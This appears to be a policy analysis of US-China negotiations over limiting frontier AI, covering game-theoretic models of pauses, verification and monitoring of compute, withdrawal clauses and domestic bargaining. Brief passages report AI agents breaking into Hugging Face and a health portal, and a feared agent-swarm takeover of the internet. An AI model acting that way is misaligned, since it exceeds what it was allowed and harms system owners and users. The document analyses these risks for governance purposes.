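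Critics object that analysts can recognise ripeness only afterwards, by inferring from the outcome of the talks whether the stalemate hurt enough. Zartman answered that one can look for evidence in advance, such as leaders admitting that they can't win or complaining about the losses from continuing. He also regarded ripeness as necessary but not sufficient, so negotiators may miss a ripe moment. This is reasonable, but it means that only a success without a hurting stalemate could count against the theory, and a failed negotiation never could.

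The AI race was not ripe for negotiation in late 2026, judged by Zartman's own signs. Trump told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", and War on the Rocks quotes a Chinese five-year plan that calls on the country to "seize the commanding heights" of science and technology. Both governments still talk as though they expect to gain. Racing also brings in money and useful products, which an ordinary arms race mostly doesn't. Stalemate would become more likely if the two countries drew level and both had expensive accidents. A runaway lead would rule it out, because the leader could expect to win.

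### Shocks and smaller steps

A crisis can change these expectations quickly. BlueDot Impact's *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements* argues that a sense of rupture in international affairs can make otherwise unrealistic proposals acceptable, using atomic energy as its example. Only months after Hiroshima, governments considered giving an international body control of the world's most dangerous nuclear plants, but they failed to agree. Although the bomb had frightened both sides, it had also shown Stalin the value of a weapon he did not yet have.

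The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 had better results. Kennedy and Khrushchev had both come close to a war that neither could have won, and within ten months their governments had set up the hotline and signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They had been negotiating a complete test ban for years, but by early 1963 the Soviets would accept two or three inspections a year and the Americans wanted at least seven. They avoided this dispute by leaving out underground tests, which were the hardest to detect from abroad, so the partial ban needed no inspectors. Fearon cites the treaty as a case in which states negotiated seriously once they had found something they could monitor.

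The smaller deal reduced public pressure for a complete ban, because it removed most of the radioactive fallout that had been the main reason for anger about testing. The two countries then conducted more tests underground than they had above ground, and a complete ban opened for signature only in 1996.

An AI incident channel could also reduce the pressure for a larger deal. In the first row of the table above, a measure that cut each side's yearly loss from having no agreement from 5 to 4 would lengthen the average wait from 12 months to 15. The longer wait would be a poor reason to refuse the measure, since it makes waiting safer. A first step could also help the two sides reach a later limit if it teaches them how to test models or measure computing power, though a telephone number alone probably wouldn't help.

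### Were the incidents of summer 2026 a shock?

Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May to resume talks on AI, before agents built with OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face that summer, so the incidents can't explain the decision to talk. But they may well have influenced what the governments decided to talk about. By mid-September, concern about catastrophic risk had put AI at the top of the summit agenda, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026). The incident channel first appeared in the published results that month, and it closely matches what had gone wrong. When Paul Triolo explained what might trigger a warning, his example was an agent breaking into outside systems.

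The incidents don't seem to have changed what either government would give up. The separate round of AI talks was repeatedly postponed after the break-in, when a frightened government would have hurried. The known damage was to an American company and an Australian health portal, so Beijing could see the incidents as an American problem. On the day the two governments announced the channel, Trump told reporters that the United States would not slow down.

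In VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council said he expects mistakes with military AI to keep killing people until a catastrophic one "forces everyone to reconsider". He also complained that there are still too few concrete scenarios of how an AI error could start or prolong a war, and wanted governments to develop them before they paid "a terrible price". The 1963 test ban supports his case for preparing early. Negotiators had spent years on the details before the Cuban missile crisis, so most of an agreement was ready when their leaders finally wanted one.

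## Commitment and verification: whether a deal would hold

The 1963 nuclear test ban needed no inspectors, but a limit on AI would be harder to monitor. Even if a crisis made both governments want a limit, each would have to believe that the other would still comply years later, when cheating might benefit the other. If either government can't credibly promise to comply, they face a commitment problem, which can prevent a deal that both want.

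### Promises from a rising power

In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Powell (2006) extended Fearon's point that states can find a settlement they both prefer to a costly war to cover disputes over things they can't split. An AI race can be an exception. Powell argued that wars happen anyway when a large and rapid shift in power is coming, because the state that is growing stronger can't bind itself to the terms it offers while it is still weak.

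Suppose two states divide one unit of value in each of two years. If they fight in the first year, the winner takes everything in both years, but the war destroys a tenth of the value. The declining state has an 80 percent chance of winning now and would have only a 20 percent chance next year. For the declining state, fighting now is worth 0.8 × 0.9 × 2, or 1.44. Peace would leave two full units to share, so the rising state could offer 1.5 and keep 0.5, which is more than the 0.36 it expects from war.

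However, the rising state can hand over at most one unit in the first year. In the second, the declining state could get only 0.18 by fighting, so its rival would have no reason to give it more. The declining state can therefore expect at most 1.18 in total from peace, so it attacks. If its chance of winning were to fall only to 60 percent, it could get up to 1.54 from peace and would not attack.

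Neither state in this example is bluffing or misinformed, so further talks would not help. *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, published by Political Violence at a Glance, explains that both states would like a guarantee that the rising state will not exploit its future strength, but both know the guarantee would become worthless. *The Armed Peace* (Leventoğlu and Slantchev, 2007) objects that this account of war is incomplete because it doesn't specify how fighting solves the commitment problem. That objection concerns what happens after a war begins and doesn't make the rising state's promise more believable.

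A deal on AI could require such promises from both sides. If China accepted a limit that kept it in second place, it would have to trust the United States not to use a growing lead against it. If the United States supplied chips in return for Chinese restraint, China could later abandon the restraint and keep the chips. Powell classed such concessions, which strengthen the other side in the next negotiation, with other sudden shifts of power. His examples include Czechoslovakia in the Munich crisis of 1938. The United States could reduce the danger by delivering chips in small batches, each after a period of compliance, so that no single delivery changed the balance much.

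### What inspectors learn

Inspections could also make promises more credible. If each side could see everything the other did, it could respond to a breach at once, and neither would need to trust the other. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) asked why states so seldom agree to arms limits with inspections, when rivals could save some of what they spend on their armed forces, which came to about $2.7 trillion worldwide in 2016. They thought fear of secret cheating could not be the whole explanation, because a state can prove its compliance by letting inspectors in.

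Their answer is that inspectors learn too much. A visit to confirm that a base holds no banned weapons may also show how to attack the base. A deal therefore requires inspections that are likely enough to expose cheating but don't give the inspecting side a military advantage so large that it breaks the deal to exploit it. Sometimes no level of inspection meets both conditions.

An example with invented numbers shows how the conditions can conflict. Suppose a state has a 10 percent chance of secretly acquiring a weapon in a given period. The attempt costs it 1, and success would leave it 40 better off than punishment would, so its expected gain is 3. The other side rewards compliance with concessions worth 10, which the state loses if its attempt succeeds, since everyone then sees the weapon, or if the other side detects a failed attempt.

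If the other side relies only on spies, it detects 20 percent of failed attempts. A state that cheats then has a 28 percent chance of losing the reward, an expected loss of 2.8, which is too little to deter it. If inspections raise detection to 30 percent, the expected loss rises to 3.7 and the state complies. But the state will refuse inspections that would also let the other side plan a successful attack.

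Coe and Vaynman found this conflict in three periods that account for almost 40 percent of the world's arming over two centuries. After the Gulf War of 1991, Iraq had nothing to hide, in their account, but it obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would use what inspectors learned to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. The inspections therefore never reassured other governments, which contributed to the war of 2003. Between the world wars, France wanted inspections to make sure Germany stayed weak, while Britain feared they would expose its own weaknesses. The interwar naval limits succeeded because governments could check battleship construction through espionage. During the Cold War, the superpowers mostly limited weapons that each could monitor alone, and accepted inspections only when they thought the risk to their secrets was fairly small.

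This may fit Fearon's view that monitoring was not the main obstacle in the SALT talks. The superpowers ruled out inspections early, which restricted them to what satellites could count, and then spent years arguing over the counts.

### Would superintelligence be easier to inspect?

Katzke and Futerman accept that Coe and Vaynman's argument applies to AI in general. An inspector can't easily tell a military AI system from a civilian one, and because both armies and businesses use the technology widely, inspections would reveal a lot about both. They expect a ban on superintelligence to be different. With current methods, a project to build it would need the very largest data centres, which satellites can see. Nobody would depend on the system yet, because the treaty would stop anyone from finishing it. States could also protect some secrets by keeping the computers that run military AI away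 from the training sites.

They add that a race is so dangerous that states should be willing to reveal some secrets to avoid one. A government that expects to win would be willing to reveal much less.

Their reply works better for a ban on superintelligence than for a cap near present levels. The companies that train today's most capable models also sell them to businesses and armed forces. In 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million. Inspectors verifying a cap would have to enter such companies' data centres, where they might learn commercial secrets and details of American military systems. Katzke and Futerman also acknowledge that a secret project would be much harder to tell from ordinary work if developers learn to spread training over many smaller sites or need far less computing power.

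### The price of deterring a breach

Inspections also cost money, and a breach matters only if the other side can't respond in time. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models both problems in a pause during which a leader and a follower stop improving their most capable systems but continue safety research. At a review, each decides whether to comply or secretly advance.

In the main example, each government values survival at 1 and complete control of the technology at a further 4. It expects half of that control if both countries pause or both advance. The chance of catastrophe is 10 percent if both pause, 20 percent if one advances and 40 percent if both do. Advancing lowers a government's payoff by 0.8, and pausing lowers it by 0.2.

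| What happens | Calculation | Value to the country |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperation: both pause | 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 | 2.5 |
| Breakout: it advances and its rival doesn't respond | 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Race: both advance | 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Waiting: it pauses while its rival advances | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 | 0.6 |

Without monitoring, each country does better by advancing, whatever the other does. This makes the game a prisoner's dilemma instead of the trust dilemma that Katzke and Futerman describe. Each country's payoff would still be 1.5 higher if both paused than if both raced.

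If monitors discover a breach in time, the other country restarts its own programme and the two race, so the cheater gets 1.0 instead of 3.2. If the chance of timely discovery is q, cheating is worth 3.2 − 2.2q on average. Complying is worth 2.5, so cheating has no advantage once q reaches about 32 percent, and monitors can deter a breach even if they would probably not discover it in time.

How much monitoring this requires depends on the response window, the time the complying country has to respond to a breach before it becomes decisive. In Gan's model, monitors discover a breach at an average rate of m per month, so the chance that they find it within a window of w months is 1 − e^(−mw). For that chance to reach 32 percent, mw must be at least ln(2.2/1.5), or about 0.383. With a 12-month window, m must be at least 0.0319, so monitors could take up to about 31 months on average to discover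 a breach and still meet the requirement.

Monitoring at rate m costs each country 27 × m. Neither will spend more than the 1.5 it gains from cooperation, so m can be at most 1.5/27, or 0.0556. Dividing 0.383 by 0.0556 gives a critical response window of 6.89 months. If the actual window is shorter than this, the countries would have to spend more on deterrence than the pause is worth to them.

This standard protects the agreement only by making cheating unattractive. A country that cheated anyway would have a 68 percent chance of success. Monitoring that caught nine breaches in ten within a year would cost each country about 5.2, more than three times its gain from cooperation. So the deal might satisfy two governments that trust each other's calculations, but probably not one that fears a reckless rival.

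### Why time runs out

Gan's follower starts six months behind and gets 81 percent of its progress by learning from the leader. When the leader stops, the follower gradually runs out of things to learn from it and has to rely on its own, slower research. Closing the six-month gap therefore takes 12 months, so the leader has 12 months to respond if it can restart immediately.

The pause stops both countries from advancing their models but not from expanding their data centres. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months, which doubles the speed of research about once a year. A secret programme that starts late in the pause therefore has more computing power than one that starts early and takes less time to catch up, even though the visible gap in capability is the same.

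| Month of the pause | Response window, months | Monitoring cost to each country | Value of the pause after that cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 1.01 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 1.20 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 1.46 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 1.80 | 0.70 |

A race is worth 1.0, so by month 24 both countries would rather race than keep cooperating. Gan's model can support cooperation only until month 18.9, when the response window reaches the critical 6.89 months. Even before then, cooperation is possible but not guaranteed, because both countries will race if each expects the other to.

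Changing one assumption at a time moves the date considerably.

| Change from the main example | Last month in which the deal can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| The leader needs one month to restart | 14.8 |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
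| The leader expects 55 percent of control in a race | 10.8 |
| Both countries do equal, verified safety research | 25.5 |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | Never |

In Gan's 36-month pause, the game stops applying after month 31.8 because a cheating follower could no longer catch up before the leader's scheduled restart. This doesn't mean that cooperation fails then.

From the start, a follower with the leader's computing power could close the gap in 4.4 months, well under the critical window. Halving the monitoring cost would cut the critical window to about 3.45 months, so even this agreement could begin, and Gan's formula implies that it would last about five months. If the two countries also had equally capable models, a breach would put the cheater ahead at once. An agreement could then start only if a lead had to be at least 6.89 months long to be decisive.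 If it had to be 12 months long, the agreement could last until month 12.4.

The United States and China may be more evenly matched than the leader and follower in Gan's main example, where the follower's own research is equivalent to using about 1.7 percent of the leader's computing power. Rhodium Group estimates that in 2027 China will have about a twelfth of American computing power under strict chip controls, or a seventh if the United States sells access. In Gan's cases closest to those estimates, a follower with roughly a fourteenth of the leader's computing power could sustain a deal until month 8.0, and one with roughly a sixth could do so until month 2.5. The comparison is loose because national totals include computers that do no AI research, but it suggests that selling chips to win Chinese agreement to a pause could make the pause harder to sustain.

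Like export controls, better security at American laboratories can lengthen the response window, and it might do more for a pause than some chip restrictions. In Gan's simulations, halving the rate at which the follower learns from the leader raises the follower's initial catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9, while slowing the follower's own research by a quarter raises it only to 13.5. Gan doesn't estimate how hard either change would be.

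### How far to trust the dates

Gan's inputs are illustrative, and there is no evidence for how much governments value survival and control, so the model's dates are a poor guide to how long a real treaty would last. The model's mechanism still applies to other cases. As computing power grows, there is less time to respond and deterrence becomes more expensive.

The result can also change with the estimated danger of a race. The main example uses a risk of 40 percent, while Gan's simulation gives 80 percent. At 80 percent, a leader that discovered a breach would rather stay paused than join the race, so its threat to restart would not deter anyone. After 6.1 months of safety research, a race becomes survivable enough for the threat to work, and the deal can hold until month 10.4, but this doesn't explain how the pause would last through its first six months. If the simulated risk is 28 percent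 instead, the countries gain so little from pausing that they would stop paying for monitoring almost immediately.

Gan also assumes that a government that discovers a breach will act on it, which governments don't always do. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American research group sceptical of arms control, complains that Washington is typically "loath to call out and seriously act upon opponents' non-compliance" because it wants to protect the negotiating process. If a country expected its rival to act on only half of the breaches it discovered, monitors would have to find 64 percent of breaches in time instead of 32. With Gan's other numbers, the critical window would rise to about 18 months, and the pause could not begin.

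Another assumption, that the follower can exploit a temporary lead, may make cheating look more useful than it is. In Gan's simulation, a follower that cheats throughout the pause overtakes the leader, but the leader restarts on schedule and still builds the most advanced system first. The breach is decisive only if the follower can use its lead, for example to disable the leader's data centres. A government that cared only about who finished first would have less reason to fear cheating.

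The model leaves out the problem that Coe and Vaynman considered central, which is that inspectors might learn secrets. Its monitoring cost covers resources such as inspectors and equipment, which they treated as negligible. If each country also lost secrets worth 0.5, it would pay at most 1.0 for monitoring. The critical window would rise to about 10.3 months, and the agreement would last just under six months instead of almost 19. Protecting secrets could therefore matter as much as making inspections cheaper.

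### What verification could supply

Scher and Thiergart (2024) say in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that inspectors could already count the chips in a data centre, install cameras and check that no chips leave. This requires little new technology but a lot of access. Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips from the factory than search for hidden data centres, because few companies make the chips and a developer might spread work on one model across many small sites. Since small sites could matter, they also think inspectors may need to watch even fairly small data centres, which weakens Katzke and Futerman's argument that a forbidden project would stand out.

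Checking what the chips do is harder. A data centre could keep records of its work, and inspectors could rerun a sample of that work on computers both sides trust. Restricting the connections between groups of chips could also let them answer users' questions but not train a large model together. To verify a limit on capabilities, the parties would have to test each other's models and confirm they were testing the right ones. Secure hardware may help them confirm this, but researchers still don't know how to test reliably for many dangerous abilities.

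Scher and Thiergart also recommend interviews and whistleblower protections, which have worked in other fields and could reveal almost any kind of breach. These might provide the modest chance of detection that Gan's example needs. A secret programme to train a frontier model would involve many engineers, any one of whom could expose it.

Scher and Thiergart judged that countries could probably verify many agreements even at short notice if they allowed intrusive access. Most of the methods they reviewed still needed years of research, and those that would protect secrets best, such as chips that prove what they have done without revealing the details, were among those that needed the most. A government that wanted a deal soon would therefore have to accept the intrusive visits that Coe and Vaynman expect it to refuse. Starting the research before the talks would make it less likely that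 a government has to accept such visits to get a deal.

### How a leader could show restraint

Even with perfect inspections, China would not know what the United States would do with a decisive advantage. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) considers how Washington could promise not to use AI to threaten other countries' survival, so that a frightened rival would be less likely to attack first. The proposals wouldn't limit what American laboratories build, but they address a fear that could also keep a follower from accepting a limit.

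Gestures that require a sacrifice can expose a bluffer in an ordinary crisis, but they don't help much here. Suppose that avoiding an attack is worth 5 to a peaceful leader and 20 to one that plans to dominate its rivals later. The aggressive leader would make any sacrifice that the peaceful one would, so the rival can't use the sacrifice to tell which leader it faces.

A promise is more convincing if the party making it would suffer for breaking it. A president could promise publicly to respect other countries' sovereignty, and Congress could require the president to get its approval before a first strike. But American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to China, particularly if the result seemed to benefit them. Other countries would also have less power to retaliate against a state with a decisive advantage. Intentions can change too, and Beijing could infer little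 from Trump's promise about what the president who takes office in January 2029 would do.

Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could put something valuable in escrow, with a third party that would return it only if the United States kept its word. For example, it might place a large number of AI chips in a country it doesn't control and use them over the internet. The host could seize or destroy the chips if the United States broke its promise. But the assets at risk would have to be worth an enormous amount to outweigh the gains from world domination, and a country with overwhelming military power might take the chips back.

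Another idea is to build AI systems that refuse to help attack other states. Developers can't yet make such refusals reliable, and a rival would need to know that the other side had no secret second system that would comply. Weapons that could fire only in response to an attack are even more speculative.

Patell and Guest concede that these measures probably would not reassure a government that was certain the United States was both ahead and hostile. They might work better on a government that was unsure of either, because it would need only enough reassurance to decide against attacking. China's position in 2026 is closer to the second case, since its laboratories are not far behind. Bessent's insistence on staying ahead does little to reassure China.

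### Terms for leaving

A government may sign an agreement more readily if it knows how it can leave. It might want to leave because its view of AI's dangers and benefits could change within a year, or because a state outside the agreement could catch up. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) argues that a treaty without a reasonable way out would attract fewer signatories and tempt those that did sign to break it. Its example is a cap on training compute signed by China and the members of NATO.

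Finke proposes that the cap last five years. During that time, a new organisation would propose conditions for raising it, based on how well countries had prepared for AI that escapes control, for catastrophic misuse and for severe social disruption. If the parties couldn't agree on the conditions, they could extend the cap for two more years or let it end. Any party could leave earlier because of extraordinary events if it gave four months' notice.

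He chose a notice period of four months so that the signatories would have a chance to respond before a newcomer outside the deal overtook them. The fastest construction of a data centre for frontier AI so far took about that long. Four months is fairly short compared with other treaties. In a sample of 86 international agreements, about 28 percent had notice periods that short or shorter.

Older treaties show why withdrawal clauses attract governments and can disappoint the other parties. The START treaty of 1991 ran for 15 years, allowed five-year extensions, and let either side withdraw on six months' notice if extraordinary events had endangered its supreme interests. The United States used a similar clause to leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, and other members still dispute whether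 that withdrawal was valid. Finke would omit the clause if no outside state had a realistic chance of building frontier AI, but by his own reasoning governments would then hesitate to sign.

If companies expect a cap to expire on a fixed date, they can spend the final year building data centres and preparing training runs, then start all the runs that day. The parties could also limit construction, but they would have to negotiate and inspect that too.

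Finke's five years would also be a long time to maintain a full pause of the kind Gan describes. Finke's own proposal is less strict, because models could keep improving under the cap. Neither of them stresses that a shorter full pause could let the leader restart while still ahead, even without inspectors. In Gan's main example, a follower that cheated from the first day would need 12 months to catch up, so a leader that restarted sooner would still be ahead, although it might have lost much of its lead. With a follower closer to China's estimated computing power in 2027, the safe period would be about eight or nine months. The two governments could start with a pause of that length and use it to get inspections working before deciding whether to renew.

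## Who counts as a counterparty: governments, ministries and companies

Trump and Xi could announce a pause of eight or nine months, but engineers at the AI companies would have to carry it out, and legislators, ministries or other governments could obstruct it. Some of these actors are counterparties, meaning that a deal needs their consent or compliance and the others must bargain with them over its terms. The rest only have an interest in the result.

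### Four tests

Four questions help to tell potential counterparties apart. Can the actor build what the deal would restrict? Can it block the deal? Could it undo the deal by staying out? Do the parties need it to carry out the deal?

An actor's ability to build a restricted system depends mostly on chips, skilled people and money. Anthropic calls computing power the most important ingredient of frontier models and says democracies have a substantial lead in it. Few states could exceed a cap on training today, but more could if training became much cheaper.

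Who can block a deal often depends on its legal form. The US Senate must approve a treaty by a two-thirds majority, so 34 of its 100 members can stop one. A president can avoid that vote with an executive agreement, but a successor can drop it more easily. Russia, Britain and France could each veto a UN Security Council resolution, but not an agreement signed only by the United States and China.

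A deal can survive even when outsiders have the restricted technology. France and China refused to sign the 1963 test ban and kept testing in the atmosphere, France until 1974 and China until 1980. The ban survived because neither was about to overtake the superpowers. In AI, whether outsiders undo a deal depends largely on how long the restriction lasts. If the parties freeze their models, an outsider two years behind that keeps improving at their former pace can't undo a one-year pause. After two years, however, it will have caught up, and the parties will probably want to resume development.

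An actor can pass several of these tests and still not need to join the negotiations if one of the parties can order it to comply. Soviet engineers, for example, built the missiles that SALT restricted, but the United States never had to bargain with them.

Counterparties also differ from other participants. A signatory puts its name to the text, but a small state with no AI industry could sign without affecting anyone's decision to comply. An adviser supplies knowledge that the parties can ignore. A guarantor promises to act if someone breaks the deal, as Britain and Italy did in 1925 when they guaranteed Germany's borders with France and Belgium. Neither responded with force when Germany sent troops into the demilitarised Rhineland in 1936. A spoiler tries to wreck the deal. The political scientist Stephen Stedman used the word in 1997 for leaders who attack peace settlements with violence,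 but a company could spoil a cap on AI without violence by secretly moving its training abroad.

The answers below are for a US-Chinese cap on training more capable models. They would be different for other deals.

| Actor | Can build a restricted system | Can block the deal | Can undo it from outside | Needed to carry it out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| China | Probably | Yes | Yes | Yes |
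| Russia | Not soon | Only in the Security Council | Over several years, or with a stolen model | No |
| European Union | Not soon | No | Over several years | Helpful, but not essential |
| Leading AI company | Yes | Through lobbying or the courts | Yes, unless its government can stop it | Yes |
| Open-weight developer | If it is near the frontier | Through lobbying | Yes, by publishing a restricted model | Yes, until it publishes |

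China told Americans that it doesn't want an all-powerful superintelligence and prefers specialised systems that make industry more productive, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A divided Trump team closes ranks ahead of AI talks with China* (2026). If that is true, China would give up little by accepting a ban on superintelligence. Washington would still need China's consent, because a government can change its intentions faster than its data centres. Chinese companies may also have different goals from their government. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, has said that his goal is artificial general intelligence, a system as capable as people in all areas.

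Russia's importance as a counterparty depends more on the subject of the talks than other countries' does. Sberbank and Yandex train language models there, but sanctions make it hard for them to buy advanced chips in quantity, so a cap could probably start without Russia. However, a rule on AI in nuclear command could not achieve much without Russia, which has the world's largest nuclear arsenal.

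The European Union can fine developers that sell general-purpose models in Europe if they break its AI Act, so it could help enforce safety rules on American and Chinese companies. But the Act exempts military systems, and member states control their own defence. The EU could not sign an agreement on military AI for France, which has nuclear weapons and a sizeable AI company, Mistral, so France itself would be the counterparty.

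An open-weight developer publishes a model's parameters so that anyone can download and run it. Governments have to negotiate with such a developer before it publishes, because afterwards no one can recall the model and the developer has nothing to offer in return for a concession. A cap on training would stop only future models, so anyone who wanted to restrict dangerous capabilities would also have to deal with the copies already in circulation.

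### Bargaining abroad and at home

Governments are not single actors either. Robert Strauss, who ran American trade negotiations in the late 1970s, said he spent as much time negotiating with Congress, industry and labour as with foreign governments. In *Diplomacy and domestic politics* (1988), the political scientist Robert Putnam called this a two-level game, in which a leader bargains with both other governments and groups at home, and a deal has to satisfy both.

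Foreign demands can help one side of a domestic argument. At the 1978 Bonn summit, West Germany agreed to additional spending and tax cuts worth 1 percent of its national product, Japan promised to aim for faster growth, and President Jimmy Carter promised to lift controls on American oil prices. The governments kept nearly all their promises. Putnam found that a minority within each government already wanted what foreigners were asking for but couldn't win without foreign pressure. Chancellor Helmut Schmidt pretended to be reluctant and "let himself be pushed" into a stimulus he privately favoured. American officials sometimes invited foreign negotiators to press them harder on oil imports.

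Putnam used the term "win-set" for all the deals a government could get approved at home. Two governments can agree only where their win-sets overlap. A small win-set makes agreement less likely, but it can get a negotiator better terms, as the contract that limited the buyer's offer did in Schelling's house sale.

The ten-unit example shows both effects. The leader would accept any share from 4 to 8, and Nash's rule gave it 6. If its legislature will approve only deals worth at least 7 to the leader, the range shrinks to between 7 and 8, and Nash's rule gives the leader 7. The follower's ruling party could likewise insist on at least 4.5 for the follower, which would otherwise get 4. But if both insist, their demands add up to 11.5 units, more than the ten available, and there is no deal, although both countries would have gained from the 6–4 split.

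A negotiator may also misjudge what his country will accept. Woodrow Wilson helped design the League of Nations, and the Senate then refused to let the United States join. Putnam called this involuntary defection, because the leader meant to keep his promise and couldn't. Foreign governments find it hard to distinguish from bad faith, so they will offer less in exchange for promises from a president known for losing votes at home.

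Putnam also pointed out that diplomats from an entrenched dictatorship can't cite domestic opposition as convincingly as those from a democracy. Xi would have trouble persuading Trump that China's legislature might reject a deal. He could more plausibly say that his armed forces or chip industry would resist it, but American officials would have few ways to check.

### Who decides in Washington

Bessent leads the AI dialogue for the United States, and his Chinese counterpart is Vice-Premier He Lifeng. The two met in New York and agreed in principle to coordinate, but the Los Angeles Times reported in mid-November that the talks had produced few tangible results.

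The Commerce Department under Howard Lutnick, not the Treasury, controls chip exports, the concession that China wants most. The State and Defense departments and the US Trade Representative all agreed with the Treasury that Megaspeed belonged on the list of restricted companies, according to Boston 25 News' *Bessent blames Lutnick's Commerce Department for not restricting Nvidia chip exports* (2026). They still had to wait because, as Bessent put it, "Commerce has the pen." The federal centre that tests advanced models also began as part of Commerce, in 2023. Exchanging testing methods with China would therefore also require help from Commerce, which Bessent, the chief negotiator, has criticised on television.

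Trump said the dispute was between an official who wants to be friendly with China and one who wants "a blow-up", according to Hindustan Times' *Trump addresses Bessent-Lutnick rift amid Nvidia-China chip row*. He said he understood both sides and would keep Lutnick. The November rule on remote access to chips was a defeat for Lutnick, but it came only after months of delay, and Trump could side with him next time.

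A split like this could help an American negotiator if he were the moderate one, because he could ask Beijing for a concession to satisfy the hardliners at home. But Bessent takes a tougher line on chips than Trump, so if Chinese officials dislike what they hear from him, they can wait for Xi to appeal to Trump. Bessent intended to raise the Nvidia affair with Chinese officials in Shenzhen, while Trump was not expected to mention it to Xi. Bessent later confirmed that the two leaders had not discussed it, The Straits Times reported.

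American officials have ruled out bargaining over export controls, but Daniel Remler of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, expected China to raise them. China has good reason to do so, since Trump has already relaxed some of the controls.

Congress has mostly used its power to investigate. Senator Ron Wyden and Representative Richard Neal, both Democrats, demanded that Lutnick preserve records of decisions about Nvidia exports, according to Financial Express' *Why is US Treasury secy Bessent criticising Commerce chief Lutnick*. Republican committee chairmen asked Jensen Huang and a Commerce official to appear, and Lutnick reportedly agreed to testify before the Senate Banking Committee on 10 December. After a spying scandal, members of both parties will be suspicious of any agreement that gives China more chips.

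Some members of Congress want much stricter limits on American AI than the White House does. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed a bill to outlaw superintelligence permanently, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). They resemble Putnam's minority in Bonn, since a Chinese offer of mutual restraint would strengthen their case. The offer could also hurt them, because Trump tells audiences that whoever wins superintelligence wins, and his supporters could accuse anyone who welcomed the offer of helping China catch up.

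### Who decides in Beijing

Xi heads the Communist Party, the state and the commission that runs the armed forces, so he could approve a limit that bound all three. Below him, responsibility for AI talks has moved from the foreign ministry, which led the Chinese delegation in Geneva in 2024, to He Lifeng, who is in charge of economic policy and trade and now handles AI with Bessent. This makes it easier to trade concessions on AI for concessions on chips or minerals, but He has no authority over the military, so other officials would have to handle the nuclear and battlefield questions.

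Much of what outsiders hear about disagreements in Beijing comes from Americans. When China announced sweeping mineral controls in October 2025, Bessent suggested that Xi might not have known about them, and a senior US official said that fighting between Chinese agencies was affecting the talks, according to The Irish Times' *Scott Bessent slams China* (2025). The same official said that He Lifeng's chief trade negotiator, Li Chenggang, had threatened retaliation "beyond all expectations" in August. If Li was already making that threat in August, it is less likely that a ministry imposed the controls without Xi's knowledge. American officials also had a reason to blame Xi's subordinates whether or not they were responsible, because it gave Xi a way to back down without admitting a mistake.

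Before the United States offered China anything in return for allowing inspectors into a data centre, it would need to know which Chinese official could agree to this. Sheila Jasanoff, who studies science and government at Harvard, told the Los Angeles Times that China has a much clearer vision of what it wants from AI. That may be true of its industrial plans, but it is less help in identifying the right official.

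A government without an independent legislature can usually approve a deal faster, but it can also abandon one faster because no court or opposition party can make it comply. The United States is less different than this suggests, since its presidents have withdrawn from arms treaties without asking Congress.

### Companies ask to slow down

American companies train the models that a limit would restrict, and they can influence which limits their government will agree to. In May 2026 Trump was due to sign an order that would have given the government 90 days to review advanced models, according to PPC Land (2026). A consultant told the publication that Trump delayed it after objections from the industry and from David Sacks, his former AI adviser. The order he signed in June allowed 30 days. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all praised it.

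Many people inside those companies want a way to slow down. In July, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), including Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic. They warned that companies and countries are under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing automated AI research, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

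Anthropic's chief executive went further in September, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that companies must improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. His reasons were the growing use of AI to build its successors and the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. He feared that a more capable swarm of agents with similar faults could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months. He had thought a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling dangerous ones.

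Amodei proposed three steps. First, companies would let outside evaluators work inside them with employee-like access, much as bank supervisors do. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to letting in such evaluators without waiting for anyone else.

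Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to do the same, and Elon Musk replied that "Dario is right." Yeni Şafak's *Top AI leaders back Amodei’s call to slow frontier development* reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind thought the essay pointed in the right direction and linked it to his company's call for an industry standards body. Microsoft's Satya Nadella backed independent auditors but didn't want a handful of companies to control the technology.

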